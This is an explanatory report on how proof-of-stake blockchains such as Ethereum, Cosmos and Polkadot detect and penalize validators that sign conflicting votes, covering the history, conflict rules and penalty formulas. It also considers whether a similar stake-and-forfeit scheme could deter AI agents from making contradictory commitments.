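# Slashing for double-signing in proof-of-stake blockchains as a model for penalizing AI agents that make contradictory commitments

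## Validators, stake and the problem of signing two versions of history

Slashing is a penalty in proof-of-stake blockchains. The participants who keep the ledger must lock up money before they can vote on it. If anyone shows that a participant signed two conflicting votes, the network's software destroys some or all of that participant's locked money, without a court hearing and regardless of intent. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks and increasingly spend money for their owners, also deal with strangers, so a similar penalty might work for them. An agent would lock up money and lose it if it made incompatible promises to different parties. How much of the mechanism could be reused depends on how much of it relies on features specific to blockchain voting.

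### The parts of a proof-of-stake network

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, with no central authority to decide which copy is right. Transactions enter it in batches called blocks, and each block refers to the block before it, so the blocks form one history. Sometimes two blocks refer to the same predecessor, which forks the history into two versions, and the network has to agree on one.

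Participants vote with digital signatures. Each signer keeps a secret key, a very long number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature, a short string, from the secret key and the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. A signed message therefore remains proof against the key's holder no matter how many strangers pass it along. However, it proves only that someone used the key, because a thief with a copy can produce equally valid signatures.

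A validator is a participant that locks up stake, which is money that fixed rules can take away, in return for the right to sign proposals for new blocks and votes on them. In Ethereum, which switched to proof of stake in September 2022, each validator starts with 32 ETH (ether, the network's own currency) and its own key pair. The public key is the validator's identity in the protocol, according to *Part 2*, the technical overview in Benjamin Edgington's online book on Ethereum, eth2book. One machine can host thousands of validators. The software picks one validator to propose a block every twelve seconds, and each validator can vote once in every 6.4-minute period. The network has a complete list of the public keys entitled to vote, so its software can determine when enough validators have agreed.

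Agreement leads to finality, after which nobody can reverse a block unless a large share of the stake has provably equivocated. A validator equivocates by signing two messages that the rules forbid the same signer to sign together, such as two different blocks for the same twelve-second slot. Each message may be allowed on its own, but signing both is an offence, and the two signed messages are enough to prove it. eth2book's *Slashing* notes that Ethereum slashes validators only for equivocation.

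Ethereum finalizes a block when validators holding two thirds of all stake vote for it, according to its documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*. In the simplest case of conflict, two rival blocks each receive votes from two thirds of the stake. Those votes add up to four thirds, so validators holding at least a third of the stake must have signed for both blocks. Overturning a final block therefore exposes at least a third of all stake to destruction.

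### Why a second vote costs nothing

Forks matter because they let people reverse payments. Vitalik Buterin, who conceived Ethereum, described the standard case in a blog post, *Slasher* (Buterin, 2014). A buyer sends coins to a seller, waits until a block records the payment, and collects the goods. The buyer then creates a rival block, attached to the same predecessor, in which the same coins go to the buyer's own account. If the network settles on the rival block, the payment to the seller no longer counts.

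Bitcoin uses proof of work to discourage miners from backing two versions of history. Miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and whoever solves it may add a block. Each puzzle incorporates the block it would extend, so computation done for one branch is useless on the other, and a miner who wants to back both has to split its machines between them. Suppose one branch has a 60% chance of winning, and full effort on the winning branch earns a reward of 1. The miner earns the most on average, 0.6, by putting all its machines on the likelier branch, compared with 0.5 if it splits them evenly.

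In proof of stake, a vote is a signature, which takes almost no computation, and the coins that back it exist on both branches. If the likelier branch has a 60% chance of winning and the reward is 1, a validator who signs only that branch expects 0.6, while one who signs both collects 1 whichever wins. Validators who don't intend to steal have this incentive too. Abellán Álvarez, Gramlich and Sedlmeir (2024) point out in their review of the security literature, *Unsealing the secrets of blockchain consensus*, that if all validators follow it, the fork may never close. This is usually called the "nothing at stake" problem, after a remark that Buterin credits to a prominent Bitcoin developer.

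Owning coins that a successful attack would devalue gives validators only a weak incentive to keep to a single branch. The value of an honest ledger is a public good, and each voter bears too little of the damage to be deterred. *Proof of Stake* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of 1,000 coin holders, each with a 1% chance of casting the vote that tips an attack that would make the coin worthless. Each would lose, on average, 1% of their holdings by joining in, so a bribe of that size is enough to buy their vote. For Ethereum's initial coin distribution, Buterin put the total bribe at between 0.3% and 8.6% of all stake, depending on how one estimates each holder's chance of tipping the result.

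### From Slasher to Casper

The use of signatures to catch participants who contradict themselves is older than blockchains. Abellán Álvarez and colleagues describe a protocol that Dolev and Strong presented in 1983, in which signatures on every message expose a machine that sends contradictory information to different recipients. Cryptocurrency designers added a fine for this behavior. Mizrahi (2014), in *Proof-of-Stake branch?*, a message to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, recalled suggesting such a penalty in 2012, when the first proof-of-stake currency, PPCoin, came out. Buterin gave the penalty its name and its best-known early design in January 2014.

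Under Slasher, an average of 64 addresses per block win the right to sign, with chances proportional to their balances. A signature earns a reward, which stays locked for about a thousand blocks. During that time, anyone who finds that one address has signed two different blocks at the same height can publish both signatures. The network then cancels the signer's reward and sends 33% of it to the person who reported the double-signing.

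PPCoin in effect ran a separate lottery on each branch of a fork, so a holder of 0.1% of the coins had a 0.1% chance of making a block on each branch and only a 0.0001% chance of making one on both. The holder could therefore try both branches and almost never leave two conflicting signatures, since even after winning on both, the holder could withhold the second block. Buterin instead drew the signers two thousand blocks ahead, long before any likely fork, so that whoever won on one branch also won on the other. Signers who backed both branches would then produce two signatures at the same height, and the penalty could not work without that evidence.

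Slasher's penalty was too small. A validator who forfeits only the reward is no worse off than one who never signed. In the example above, signing both branches still beats the 0.6 from signing honestly unless the chance that somebody reports the pair in time exceeds 40%. The remedy was to require a deposit that a cheating validator would lose. Vlad Zamfir, then a researcher with the Ethereum project, explains the reasoning in *The History of Casper* (Zamfir, 2016): if the reward X is interest at rate r on a deposit, then the deposit is about X/r, and the cheat loses all of it. At 5% interest, the deposit is twenty times the reward. In the same example, this makes double-signing worse than signing honestly once the chance of a report passes about 2%. A large deposit can therefore make up for unreliable detection, which will matter for agents because nobody watches their promises as closely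 as validators' votes.

Zamfir came to this view in September 2014 and later learned that several others, including Jae Kwon, had reached it independently. *Tendermint* (Kwon, 2014) set out nearly the whole mechanism in a few paragraphs. Validators lock coins in a bond. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, anyone can put the two signatures into a short evidence transaction, and once that transaction is in the blockchain, the validator loses the bond. A validator who wants to leave must wait a fixed period to withdraw the coins, and the evidence must arrive before that period ends. This withdrawal delay is a compromise. Buterin pointed out in November 2014 that a signer who has taken back the deposit can no longer lose it by signing a rival version of old history. Permanent deposits would close the gap, but he feared that they would turn the first signers into a hereditary nobility.

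*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) gave the scheme the form that Ethereum later built on. Its two rules define which pairs of votes a validator may not cast. A validator who breaks either rule forfeits the entire deposit, and whoever submits the evidence receives a small finder's fee from it. Ethereum today usually takes far less. Buterin and Griffith proved that two conflicting blocks cannot both become final unless validators with at least a third of the deposits have broken a rule, a property they call accountable safety. Earlier drafts had four rules, but Buterin and Griffith cut two so that a violation would never depend on the state of the chain. Someone who has seen none of the blockchain's history can therefore still judge whether a pair of votes breaks the rules. This looks like the design's most attractive feature for use outside blockchains.

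Some engineers doubt that the penalty has to be slashing. Adler argues in *Slashing is Not Required to Solve Nothing-at-Stake* that any sufficient cost will do, and proposes freezing the offender's coins. The network keeps issuing new coins to everyone else during the freeze, so the offender's share shrinks. Freezing a small holder's coins until the supply has grown by about 3% reduces that share as much as destroying one coin in 32 would, although at common issuance rates this might take from several months to more than a year. The equivalence depends on dilution. An agent that had put up dollars would lose only the interest, so for agents freezing and destroying a deposit would be different penalties. A blog post, *The case against slashing?*, adds that a number of related voting protocols run without slashing.

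### The same penalty for AI agents

Firms that trade with each other can usually rely on contracts, courts and long acquaintance. An AI agent that buys from an unknown agent for a few cents has little of this, because a lawsuit would cost more than the purchase and the seller may have been created that morning. Such trade has begun. By the middle of 2025, software had made only about 1,500 payments on the blockchain Base through x402, a protocol for buying web services automatically. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had passed 138 million, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) in Fortune. More than 87% of the payments were for under ten cents, and no person approved them individually. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying?* puts the total value on three blockchains at only about $52.7 million since May 2025, and *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou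 and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating the number of payments as a measure of adoption, because interested parties can manufacture them. Reputation scores could substitute for acquaintance, but they have worked badly so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the public registries in which agents collect ratings and found that faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. It flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fakes. An agent with a bad record can also return under a new identity, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges.

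Money that an agent has locked up in advance is harder to fake, and it stays behind if the agent vanishes. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of these markets, treats stake as an addition to what a cheat can lose. Under the proposal examined here, an agent locks up stake and signs its public commitments, and it loses the stake only if someone produces two that conflict. Suppose a haulier's agent signs a promise to carry one customer's goods in a particular truck on 4 March, and an hour later signs another promising the same truck to someone else for the whole of that day. Each promise is acceptable on its own. Either customer, or any third party who compares the two, could submit the signatures and trigger the penalty. If the agent had signed only the first promise and the truck had never turned up, the agent would keep its stake.

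That makes the proposal narrower than what most writers on agents have asked for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for commitment devices, such as escrow payments and legal contracts, arguing that rational parties often fail to cooperate because they cannot bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the party will follow through. A penalty for contradiction assures the customer only that the agent has not signed away the same truck twice, or will pay if it has. Such a penalty may also be less dangerous than full commitment, which the same paper links to extortion and brinkmanship.

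Nobody seems to run such a scheme for agents yet. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard behind the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, mentions stake, but as backing for third parties who check an agent's work by re-running it. It leaves slashing to others. The nearest existing design is *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), in which supply-chain companies post bonds and sign claims about goods. A company loses its bond if two of its own claims cannot both be true, as when it certifies unbroken refrigeration but its log records a warm spell, or if it reports shipping out more than it took in. When two companies contradict each other, neither loses its bond and people sort out the dispute, because the contradiction shows that somebody is wrong but not who.

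The attraction in every version is that the penalty is self-enforcing, needing neither a judge nor the signer's goodwill. A fixed rule is applied to two signed messages, and the money left the signer's control before the offence. But somebody still has to find both messages, and a functioning system has to accept the evidence and hold the stake. For validators that system is the blockchain they themselves run, and Buterin and Griffith conceded that an attacker who won control of block production could stop the penalty. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) goes further and describes how validators could coordinate an equivocation without risking their stake. An agent does not usually run the ledger that holds its deposit, so it may be easier to punish than a validator in this respect.

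## The rules that decide when two signed votes conflict

Automatic slashing needs a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether two signed messages conflict. Ethereum's rule for votes fits in two lines of code, and its rule for block proposals is about as simple. Both can be this simple because the protocol specifies every field of the messages that validators sign.

### What an Ethereum vote contains

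Ethereum groups its slots into 6.4-minute epochs of 32, and each validator votes once per epoch. Several hundred thousand validators cannot all vote on every block, so they vote on checkpoints, the blocks at the start of each epoch. Each vote links two checkpoints, a source and a target. The source is the latest checkpoint that, as far as the validator knows, already has the backing of two thirds of the stake. The target is the checkpoint that the validator wants to add to the settled history, normally that of the current epoch. The vote identifies each by its epoch number and its hash, a short fingerprint of that exact block. In shorthand, a vote with its source in epoch 4 and its target in epoch 5 is 4→5. Each vote also includes a head vote for the block that the validator considers the newest on the chain.

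When validators with two thirds of the stake sign the same link, they justify its target if the source is already justified. The chain's first block is justified from the start. A justified checkpoint becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake sign a link from it to a checkpoint in the next epoch. When the network runs smoothly, every validator votes 4→5, then 5→6, then 6→7, and the 5→6 votes both justify checkpoint 6 and finalize checkpoint 5.

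eth2book describes the two halves of a vote as commitments of different strength. By signing a target, a validator undertakes not to abandon that checkpoint if two thirds of the stake turn out to back it too. By signing the same checkpoint as a source an epoch later, it confirms that it has seen this backing, and the undertaking becomes unconditional. The slashing rules exist to stop validators from going back on these commitments, but the rules themselves only compare fields.

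### Double proposals, double votes and surround votes

A validator makes a double proposal if it signs two different blocks for the same slot. *Gloas*, the draft specification of an Ethereum upgrade, gives the test in code. The software takes two signed block headers, which are short summaries that depend on everything in the block. It checks that the headers have the same slot number and proposer, that they differ, and that both signatures are valid. Any difference between the blocks counts, even if their payments are identical and only the "graffiti" field, where proposers can write what they like, has changed. A validator can resend the same block as often as it wants, since identical copies don't count as different blocks.

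A double vote is a pair of different votes with the same target epoch. The sources may differ, so 3→5 and 4→5 conflict. Two votes with the same source and target but different head votes also conflict, because the test compares the entire votes. The protocol uses head votes to choose between recent blocks, so this last kind of conflict doesn't affect finality. eth2book explains that the designers extended slashing to head votes because the mechanism already existed.

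In a surround vote, the span of one vote contains the span of another, so source1 < source2 and target2 < target1. A validator that signs 2→6 and 3→5, in either order, has broken the rule against surround votes. According to eth2book.info's *Part 3*, the code checks only whether the first vote in the report surrounds the second, so whoever reports the pair has to list the surrounding vote first.

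| One vote | Another vote by the same validator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4→5, for checkpoint X | 4→5, for rival checkpoint Y | Double vote |
| 3→5 | 4→5 | Double vote: the target epochs match |
| 2→6 | 3→5 | Surround vote: 2 < 3 and 5 < 6 |
| 3→5 | 4→6 | Legal: the spans overlap, but neither contains the other |
| 4→5, on branch X | 4→6, on rival branch Y | Legal: the targets differ and the sources match |

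In the last pair, the validator changes sides. Suppose a network fault in epoch 5 leaves half the validators voting for X and half for Y. Neither checkpoint reaches two thirds, so checkpoint 4 remains the latest justified one. To agree again in epoch 6, some validators have to vote for the branch they did not back before. A rule against ever supporting two branches would slash them for repairing the fork. Their earlier votes committed them to a checkpoint only if two thirds of the stake backed it, which never happened.

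It would be different if a validator had voted 5→6 on branch X and then 4→7 on branch Y. In the first vote, it confirmed that checkpoint 5 on branch X had the backing of two thirds of the stake. In the second, it went back to checkpoint 4 as if checkpoint 5 had never received that backing. Since 4 < 5 and 6 < 7, the later vote surrounds the earlier one. More generally, when a validator's votes are listed in order of target epoch, the surround rule forbids the source epoch from decreasing.

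### Why the two voting rules protect finality

Together, the two voting rules give Ethereum accountable safety, the guarantee that two conflicting checkpoints become final only if at least a third of the stake breaks a rule. The proof relies on the overlap between any two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake. The steps below follow Buterin and Griffith, with example epoch numbers added. Suppose checkpoint A in epoch 5 and checkpoint B in epoch 8 are both final, on different branches.

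1. Each epoch has at most one justified checkpoint. If it had two, two thirds of the stake would have voted for each, and at least a third would have signed two different votes with the same target epoch. This step uses the double-vote rule. If it fails, the offending third has already come to light, so the remaining steps can assume that it holds.
2. Since A is final, two thirds of the stake signed a link 5→6 from A to a checkpoint A′ on the same branch.
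3. Since B is justified, an unbroken series of links leads to it from the chain's first block, each with the backing of two thirds. No checkpoint in that series can lie in epoch 5 or 6. By step 1 it would have to be A or A′ itself, which would make A an ancestor of B, and the two would not be on different branches.
4. The series must therefore jump over both epochs at some point, for example with a link 3→8. Two thirds signed that link and two thirds signed 5→6, so at least a third signed both. Since 3 < 5 and 6 < 8, all of them broke the surround rule.

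The same argument works for any two epochs. If A is in epoch a and B is in a later one, the series has to jump from before a to after a+1. If A and B are in the same epoch, step 1 is enough.

The culprits in step 4 need not include validators who were merely deceived. For example, three groups might each hold a third of the stake when a network fault stops the first two from receiving each other's messages. The third group votes with the first to finalize A and later with the second to finalize B. Validators in the first two groups have each voted on only one branch, so they are not slashed, but every validator in the third group has signed a conflicting pair of votes.

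The proof fails without the requirement that a final checkpoint have a link to the next epoch. Suppose that a link 5→7 were enough to make A final. Epoch 6 would then be free on A's branch, and the rival branch could use it, with links 3→6, 6→8 and 8→9. None of these surrounds 5→7 or shares its target, so every validator could sign all of them. Both branches would then have final checkpoints without anyone breaking a rule. In *Combining GHOST and Casper*, Buterin, Hernandez and colleagues (2020) prove a version of the theorem for Ethereum's full protocol that allows longer links, but only if every checkpoint in between is also justified. If A's branch has a justified checkpoint at epoch 6, the rival branch cannot justify one there unless a third of the stake double-votes.

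The same paper distinguishes the claim that a third of the stake must have misbehaved from the stronger claim that anyone who has seen all the messages can prove which third it was. If validators could cheat without leaving proof, the paper notes, otherwise honest ones might be tempted to do so. Older voting protocols guarantee safety only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Under Casper's rules, a larger coalition can still finalize two conflicting histories, but it leaves the evidence needed to slash it.

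The two-thirds threshold is a compromise between two kinds of attack. If finality requires a share p of the stake, then validators holding at least 2p − 1 of the stake must equivocate to finalize two conflicting checkpoints, while validators holding just over 1 − p can block finality by not voting. At p = 2/3, both 2p − 1 and 1 − p equal one third. Raising p to 90% would expose at least 80% of the stake to slashing in a conflict, but validators with just over 10% of the stake could then block finality. These rules cannot penalize validators who stop voting, because they sign no conflicting votes. The same problem arises with AI agents that simply fail to do what they committed to.

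The theorem also assumes a stable list of voters. If the validators who finalized A all left before others finalized B, nobody would have signed both links. Buterin and Griffith describe this attack and counter it by requiring votes from two thirds of both the old and the new validator set. Ethereum instead limits how fast validators can join and leave, to about 0.0015% of the set per epoch according to eth2book. The guaranteed loss is therefore very slightly less than a third.

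Little of this theorem carries over to agents, because an agent that promises one truck to two customers causes harm on its own, without needing the agreement of two thirds of a group. The tests that compare two messages from the same signer do not depend on the theorem, though, and could still be useful for agents.

### Cosmos and the light-client attack

Blockchains in the Cosmos family use voting software called CometBFT, a descendant of Kwon's Tendermint. Its validators decide on one block at a time, identified by its height in the chain. They vote in numbered rounds, moving to another if one fails. Each round has two types of vote, a prevote and then a precommit. Under the duplicate-vote rule in the Cosmos documentation, two votes conflict if they have the same validator, height, round and type but different blocks. A vote for "nil", meaning no block, counts as a vote for a different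 block. The validator must have belonged to the validator set at that height, and both signatures must be valid for that chain, so that nobody can use a vote from a test network as evidence on the real one.

A validator that precommits to both block X and block Y at height 100 in round 0 has equivocated. Prevoting for X and then precommitting to nil in the same round is not equivocation, because the votes are of different types. Precommitting to X in round 0 and to Y in round 1 is not equivocation either, although it might be part of an attack. The protocol lets validators switch blocks between rounds only if they have seen enough newer votes for the other block. The two precommits do not show whether the validator had seen those votes, so the duplicate-vote test cannot detect an amnesia attack, in which validators disregard their earlier precommits.

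Ethereum avoids much of this problem through the source field. A validator has to sign its grounds for each vote as part of the vote, so an unjustified retreat shows up as a lower source epoch than in its earlier vote. The same method could be useful outside blockchains when the legality of a message depends on what its signer knew. The protocol can require the signer to state the relevant part of that knowledge in a field.

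Cosmos chains also punish light-client attacks, which a pair of votes is not enough to prove. A light client is a program, such as a phone wallet, that checks the signatures on selected block headers instead of following the whole blockchain. It can skip from a header it trusts to a much later one if validators with more than a third of the earlier voting power have signed the later header. As long as less than a third of the voting power is faulty, at least one of those signers must be correct. In a light-client attack, a larger faulty group signs a false block and shows it only to the light client. Full nodes, the computers that follow the whole chain, still agree on the real block and detect no fork.

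Cosmos' *Light Client Attack Detector* sets out a defence in which the client, after accepting a header, asks a few other nodes (four in the document's example) for theirs at the same height. If one differs, the client retraces the headers that led it to the new block and looks for the last height at which the two versions agree. It sends that height and the conflicting block to the full nodes. A full node accepts the evidence if its own block at the disputed height is different and the signatures on the false block would have convinced a client that started from the agreed height. The evidence therefore implicates more than a third of the voting power. The defence works only if at least one of the nodes the client consults is honest. If a node offers a different header but cannot support it with signatures, the client has no proof of an attack and replaces the node.

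In this case the evidence contains only one signed block, which is compared with the blockchain instead of a second signed message. A validator could therefore be guilty without having signed anything else at that height. This makes the offence broader than equivocation, but whoever judges it needs a copy of the agreed history. A comparable rule for AI agents would penalize an agent for signing a statement that contradicts a public record, and it would work only where there is a record that everyone accepts.

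Polkadot, another proof-of-stake network, has a longer list of offences. Its *Offenses and Slashes* treats a validator as equivocating if it produces two blocks in one time slot, votes for different chains in one round of finality voting, or backs more than one block in one round. A validator also equivocates if it backs a block and later casts an ordinary vote that the same block is valid, to hide its role as the backer. Both messages support the block, and they conflict only because the protocol gives backers and checkers separate roles. A conflict rule can therefore forbid combinations that involve no logical contradiction. Polkadot lists votes for invalid blocks as a separate category, since showing that a validator was wrong requires someone to check the block as well as the signatures.

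### What makes a conflict rule checkable by machine

A conflict rule that software can apply to a stranger's messages has four properties. The messages have fixed fields. Each message belongs to a position, such as a slot, and a signer may sign only one message per position. Software can determine whether two messages conflict from the messages alone, without context or evidence of intent. An honest signer can always follow the rule.

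Because the votes have fixed fields, every test above only checks whether two values are equal or which of two numbers is larger, and no step requires interpretation. For this to work, the signed message has to contain the numbers. A Casper vote could have identified its checkpoints by hash alone, since anyone with the blockchain could look up their heights, but Buterin and Griffith put the heights in the vote, so the surround test needs no lookup.

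Whether two different signed messages conflict depends mainly on whether they fill the same position. Two different blocks, for example, conflict only because the protocol allows a proposer one block per slot. For Ethereum votes the position is the target epoch, and for CometBFT votes it is the combination of height, round and type. The surround rule is the exception. It compares votes in different positions, so it needs two further numbers. A network also doesn't have to punish every validator that fills a position twice. The Ethereum draft adds a new vote on whether a block's contents arrived in time, but no slashing for a validator that signs both yes and no for the same slot.

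Judging only the two signed messages leaves some misconduct unpunished. For example, an Ethereum validator can sign a vote whose target does not descend from its source. The vote contradicts itself, because the validator commits to a checkpoint and abandons it in the same message. The protocol treats the vote as invalid but does not slash the validator. Proving the offence would require knowing how the blocks are connected. The two rules that Buterin and Griffith cut from Casper also depended on information outside the messages. Both required certain votes to rest on checkpoints that were already justified, which can be checked only by counting other validators' votes.

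The surround rule also punishes harmless conduct. If a validator signs 2→6 and 3→5 and all the checkpoints lie on one branch, it has broken the rule without ever supporting a rival history. eth2book describes several proposals for narrower rules. One, by the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake, would punish a vote that jumps over one of the validator's own finalizing votes only if the two targets conflict. That seems fairer, but it again requires knowledge of the block tree, to decide whether the targets conflict. According to eth2book, none of the proposals caught on because the current rules are good enough and people have already put much work into verifying them.

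Intent doesn't matter either. A validator that signs two conflicting votes because of a configuration mistake breaks the same rule as an attacker, and the signatures look the same. Disregarding intent is easier to defend if avoiding the offence takes little effort, which makes the fourth property more important than it may seem.

A single validator can follow these rules by keeping track of two numbers. Teku, one of the programs people use to run validators, stores the highest source epoch and the highest target epoch that each validator has signed. It signs a new vote only if the source is no lower than the stored one and the target is higher than the stored one. The target condition rules out a double vote and prevents any earlier vote from surrounding the new one. The source condition prevents the new vote from surrounding an earlier one. If a proposed vote fails the check, Teku doesn't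 sign it. A validator can always abstain in this way, and it pays roughly what a correct vote would have earned, which is much less than the penalty for being slashed.

If every validator stayed silent, however, the network would stop, so the rules must also leave honest validators a way to make progress. Buterin and Griffith prove that they do, a property called plausible liveness. Suppose the latest justified checkpoint is in epoch 6 and the highest target anyone has voted for is in epoch 9, perhaps on another branch. Honest validators can all vote 6→10 on a branch that descends from checkpoint 6. Because no one has voted for a target later than epoch 9, this new vote is neither a double vote nor surrounded by an earlier vote. It also surrounds none of the honest validators' earlier votes, because none of them has a source later than epoch 6. If the honest validators hold two thirds of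 the stake, their votes justify checkpoint 10, and voting 10→11 then finalizes it.

Slashing rules can conflict with the rest of a protocol. Ethereum also has a rule that tells validators which branch to vote for, and Buterin and colleagues show that a simple version of it could lead an honest validator into a surround vote. The validator would vote with a recent source, and the rule would then send it to a branch whose latest justified checkpoint was older. They changed the rule so that validators ignore branches that have not caught up with the latest justified checkpoint, and then proved that a validator following the protocol never breaks a slashing rule. A conflict rule for AI agents would need the same check against the instructions the agents follow.

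## From two signatures to a lost stake

*Too Late to Slash* defines slashing as three steps: generating evidence, verifying it and applying the penalty. For double-signing, the evidence is a pair of conflicting votes, which somebody has to find. Ethereum and the Cosmos networks carry out these steps differently and impose very different penalties. An isolated double vote now costs an Ethereum validator about 0.2% of its stake, compared with 5% on the Cosmos Hub, the oldest Cosmos network.

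### Ethereum: two penalties and a 36-day wait

A validator with 32 ETH votes 4→5 for checkpoint X and then 4→5 for its rival Y. Validators broadcast their votes to the whole network, so anyone with the right software can collect both. A million validators would cast 225 million votes a day, and a watcher has to compare each new vote with the same validator's earlier ones, which eth2book says can be intensive work. A watcher who finds the pair sends both signed votes to other nodes, and a proposer who receives them can include them in a block.

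Every node that receives the block checks the evidence again. For a double proposal, the software applies the conflict rule, then checks whether the network can still punish the validator, and finally verifies both signatures. The validator can be punished only if it has started its duties, has not been slashed before and has not reached the date on which it can withdraw, so the watcher must act before that date. *process_proposer_slashing Test Specification*, an AI-generated summary of the draft code, lists these checks.

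Under Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, the specification now in force, the network then marks the validator as slashed and puts it in the queue to leave. It postpones the validator's withdrawal until at least 8,192 epochs (about 36 days) after the slashing. At the same time, it adds the validator's balance to a running record of recently slashed stake and deducts an initial penalty of 1/4,096 of that balance, which is 0.0078 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH.

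During the wait, the network treats the validator as offline, so it earns nothing for voting and pays the usual penalty for each missed vote. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (Neuder and Monnot, 2023) gives a formula for the total, which comes to about 0.057 ETH with 34.2 million ETH staked, seven times the initial penalty. The total can grow much larger if the network stops finalizing blocks, because Ethereum then drains the balances of absent validators at an increasing rate. A drain lasting 1,024 epochs, or about four and a half days, would cost a 32 ETH validator another 1 ETH. Because slashed validators are also subject to the drain, no one can escape it by getting slashed on purpose.

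The correlation penalty normally falls halfway through the wait, about 18 days after the slashing. It depends on how much other stake the network has slashed:

correlation penalty = balance × min(1, 3 × S/T)

S is the stake slashed during the previous 36 days, including the validator's own, and T is all the stake currently voting. Because the penalty is calculated at the halfway point, S covers the 18 days on either side of the offence. Validators caught first in an attack therefore lose more stake if their accomplices are caught later.

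| Loss for a 32 ETH validator | Slashed alone | With 1% of all stake | With a third of all stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | 0.0078 ETH | 0.0078 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Missed votes over 36 days | 0.057 ETH | 0.057 ETH | at least 0.057 ETH |
| Correlation penalty | 0.00009 ETH | 0.96 ETH | all that remains |
| Total | 0.065 ETH | 1.02 ETH | 32 ETH |

Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* gives the correlation penalty for a lone validator, and the others follow from the formulas. A validator that acts alone risks very little. The fine would not deter it if it could earn more than 0.065 ETH by signing two blocks, although it would also lose more than a month of income.

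### What the Pectra upgrade changed

Until Ethereum activated the Pectra upgrade on 7 May 2025, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH for a standard validator. The reduction was a side effect of EIP-7251, a proposal in Pectra that raised a validator's maximum balance from 32 to 2,048 ETH so that large operators could merge their many small validators and reduce the number of messages on the network. Neuder and Monnot pointed out that at the old rate a merged validator would lose 64 ETH for a single mistake. An operator with 64 separate validators would have lost only 1 ETH if one of them made the same mistake, so merging would have looked too risky.

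Neuder and Monnot suggested a flat initial penalty of 1 ETH, or one that grew more slowly than the balance. The final rules instead set it at 1/4,096 of the validator's balance, so the largest validator pays 0.5 ETH. By then, few people defended the old penalty. It was meant to make deliberate self-slashing costly, but Edgington writes in eth2book that he could not see what anyone would gain by slashing themselves. He argues that in practice the penalty had only punished small operators for configuration errors, and he wanted it removed.

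Pectra divided the initial penalty by 128 but left the missed-vote charges in place, so a lone offender's total loss fell only about sixteenfold, from 1.06 ETH to 0.065 ETH. The upgrade also stopped rounding the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH. Under the old rounding, a 32 ETH validator slashed along with 1% of the stake paid no correlation penalty instead of 0.96 ETH, so its total loss is nearly the same before and after the upgrade. For a validator with 2,048 ETH that offends alone, the more precise calculation adds a correlation penalty of about 0.37 ETH.

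These rules still applied in December 2026. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was due to reach the Hoodi test network on 15 December, and Cryptured's *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet* (2026) reported no date for the main network. The draft upgrade keeps the divisor of 4,096 but addresses a side effect of mass slashing. *EIP-8045* (D'Amato and Busa, 2025) explains that the network can still pick slashed validators to propose blocks but treats those blocks as invalid, so their slots stay empty. The Ethereum Foundation's *Soldogn Interop Recap* (2026) reported that developers had narrowed the planned remedy to proposal duties in the near future and included faster exits in a test version of the upgrade.

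### Cosmos: a flat rate and a permanent ban

On a Cosmos chain, the nodes that count votes also check for conflicting votes. Cosmos' *ADR 005* (2023) describes how a node that receives two such votes from one validator turns them into an evidence message and sends it to its neighbours. Each node verifies the evidence independently before deciding whether to put it in a block.

The evidence must also be recent. Under the rules in the Cosmos documentation, it expires once its age exceeds both a maximum number of blocks and a maximum length of time. Requiring both means evidence can remain valid if the chain halts for a week, since time passes but no blocks are added.

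After a block records the evidence, the voting software reports the offence to the application, the part of the blockchain's software that keeps the accounts. According to Cosmos' *x/evidence*, the application then slashes a fixed fraction of the validator's stake, jails the validator by removing it from the set of voters, and tombstones it so that it can never return.

The Cosmos Hub takes 5%, according to both Valopers' *Parameters of Cosmos* and Figment's *Cosmos Hub*. The application calculates this from the stake at the time of the offence. Suppose a validator had 1 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, staked with it when it double-signed. Most of those coins would usually belong to people who had delegated them to the validator. If the owners of 400,000 ATOM have since started to withdraw them or moved them to another validator, the network still takes 50,000 ATOM, including some from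 those 400,000. Otherwise the best-informed owners could avoid the loss by withdrawing or moving their coins before the offence was discovered.

Ethereum calculates the penalty from the validator's balance when the evidence arrives, so it has to keep offenders from reducing their balance before then. A large validator can ask to withdraw part of its stake without leaving, but the request must go through the exit queue and then wait another 27 hours. beaconcha.in's *Understanding validator queues* explains that the network cancels the request if it slashes the validator during that time.

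The Hub punishes absence much more mildly. A validator that signs fewer than 5% of the last 10,000 blocks loses 0.01% of its stake, one five-hundredth of the penalty for double-signing, and can return after ten minutes in jail. Tombstoning, which bars a validator's key, would add little to the punishment of an AI agent. A banned validator operator who wants to start again with a new key must persuade people to delegate coins to an unknown validator. An agent without a reputation to lose could replace its key for free, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the lost stake.

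### Why offenders who act together pay more

Polkadot punishes isolated faults even more lightly than Ethereum does, but its penalty rises faster with the number of offenders. If x of its n active validators equivocate, each loses a fraction min((3x/n)², 1) of the stake behind it, so doubling the number of offenders quadruples the rate, up to the cap. In Polkadot's example, one offender among 100 validators loses 0.09%. Five offenders would each lose 2.25%, and twenty would each lose 36%.

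| Share of the network equivocating | Ethereum, correlation penalty | Polkadot | Cosmos Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.09% | 5% |
| 5% | 15% | 2.25% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| One third | 100% | 100% | 5% |

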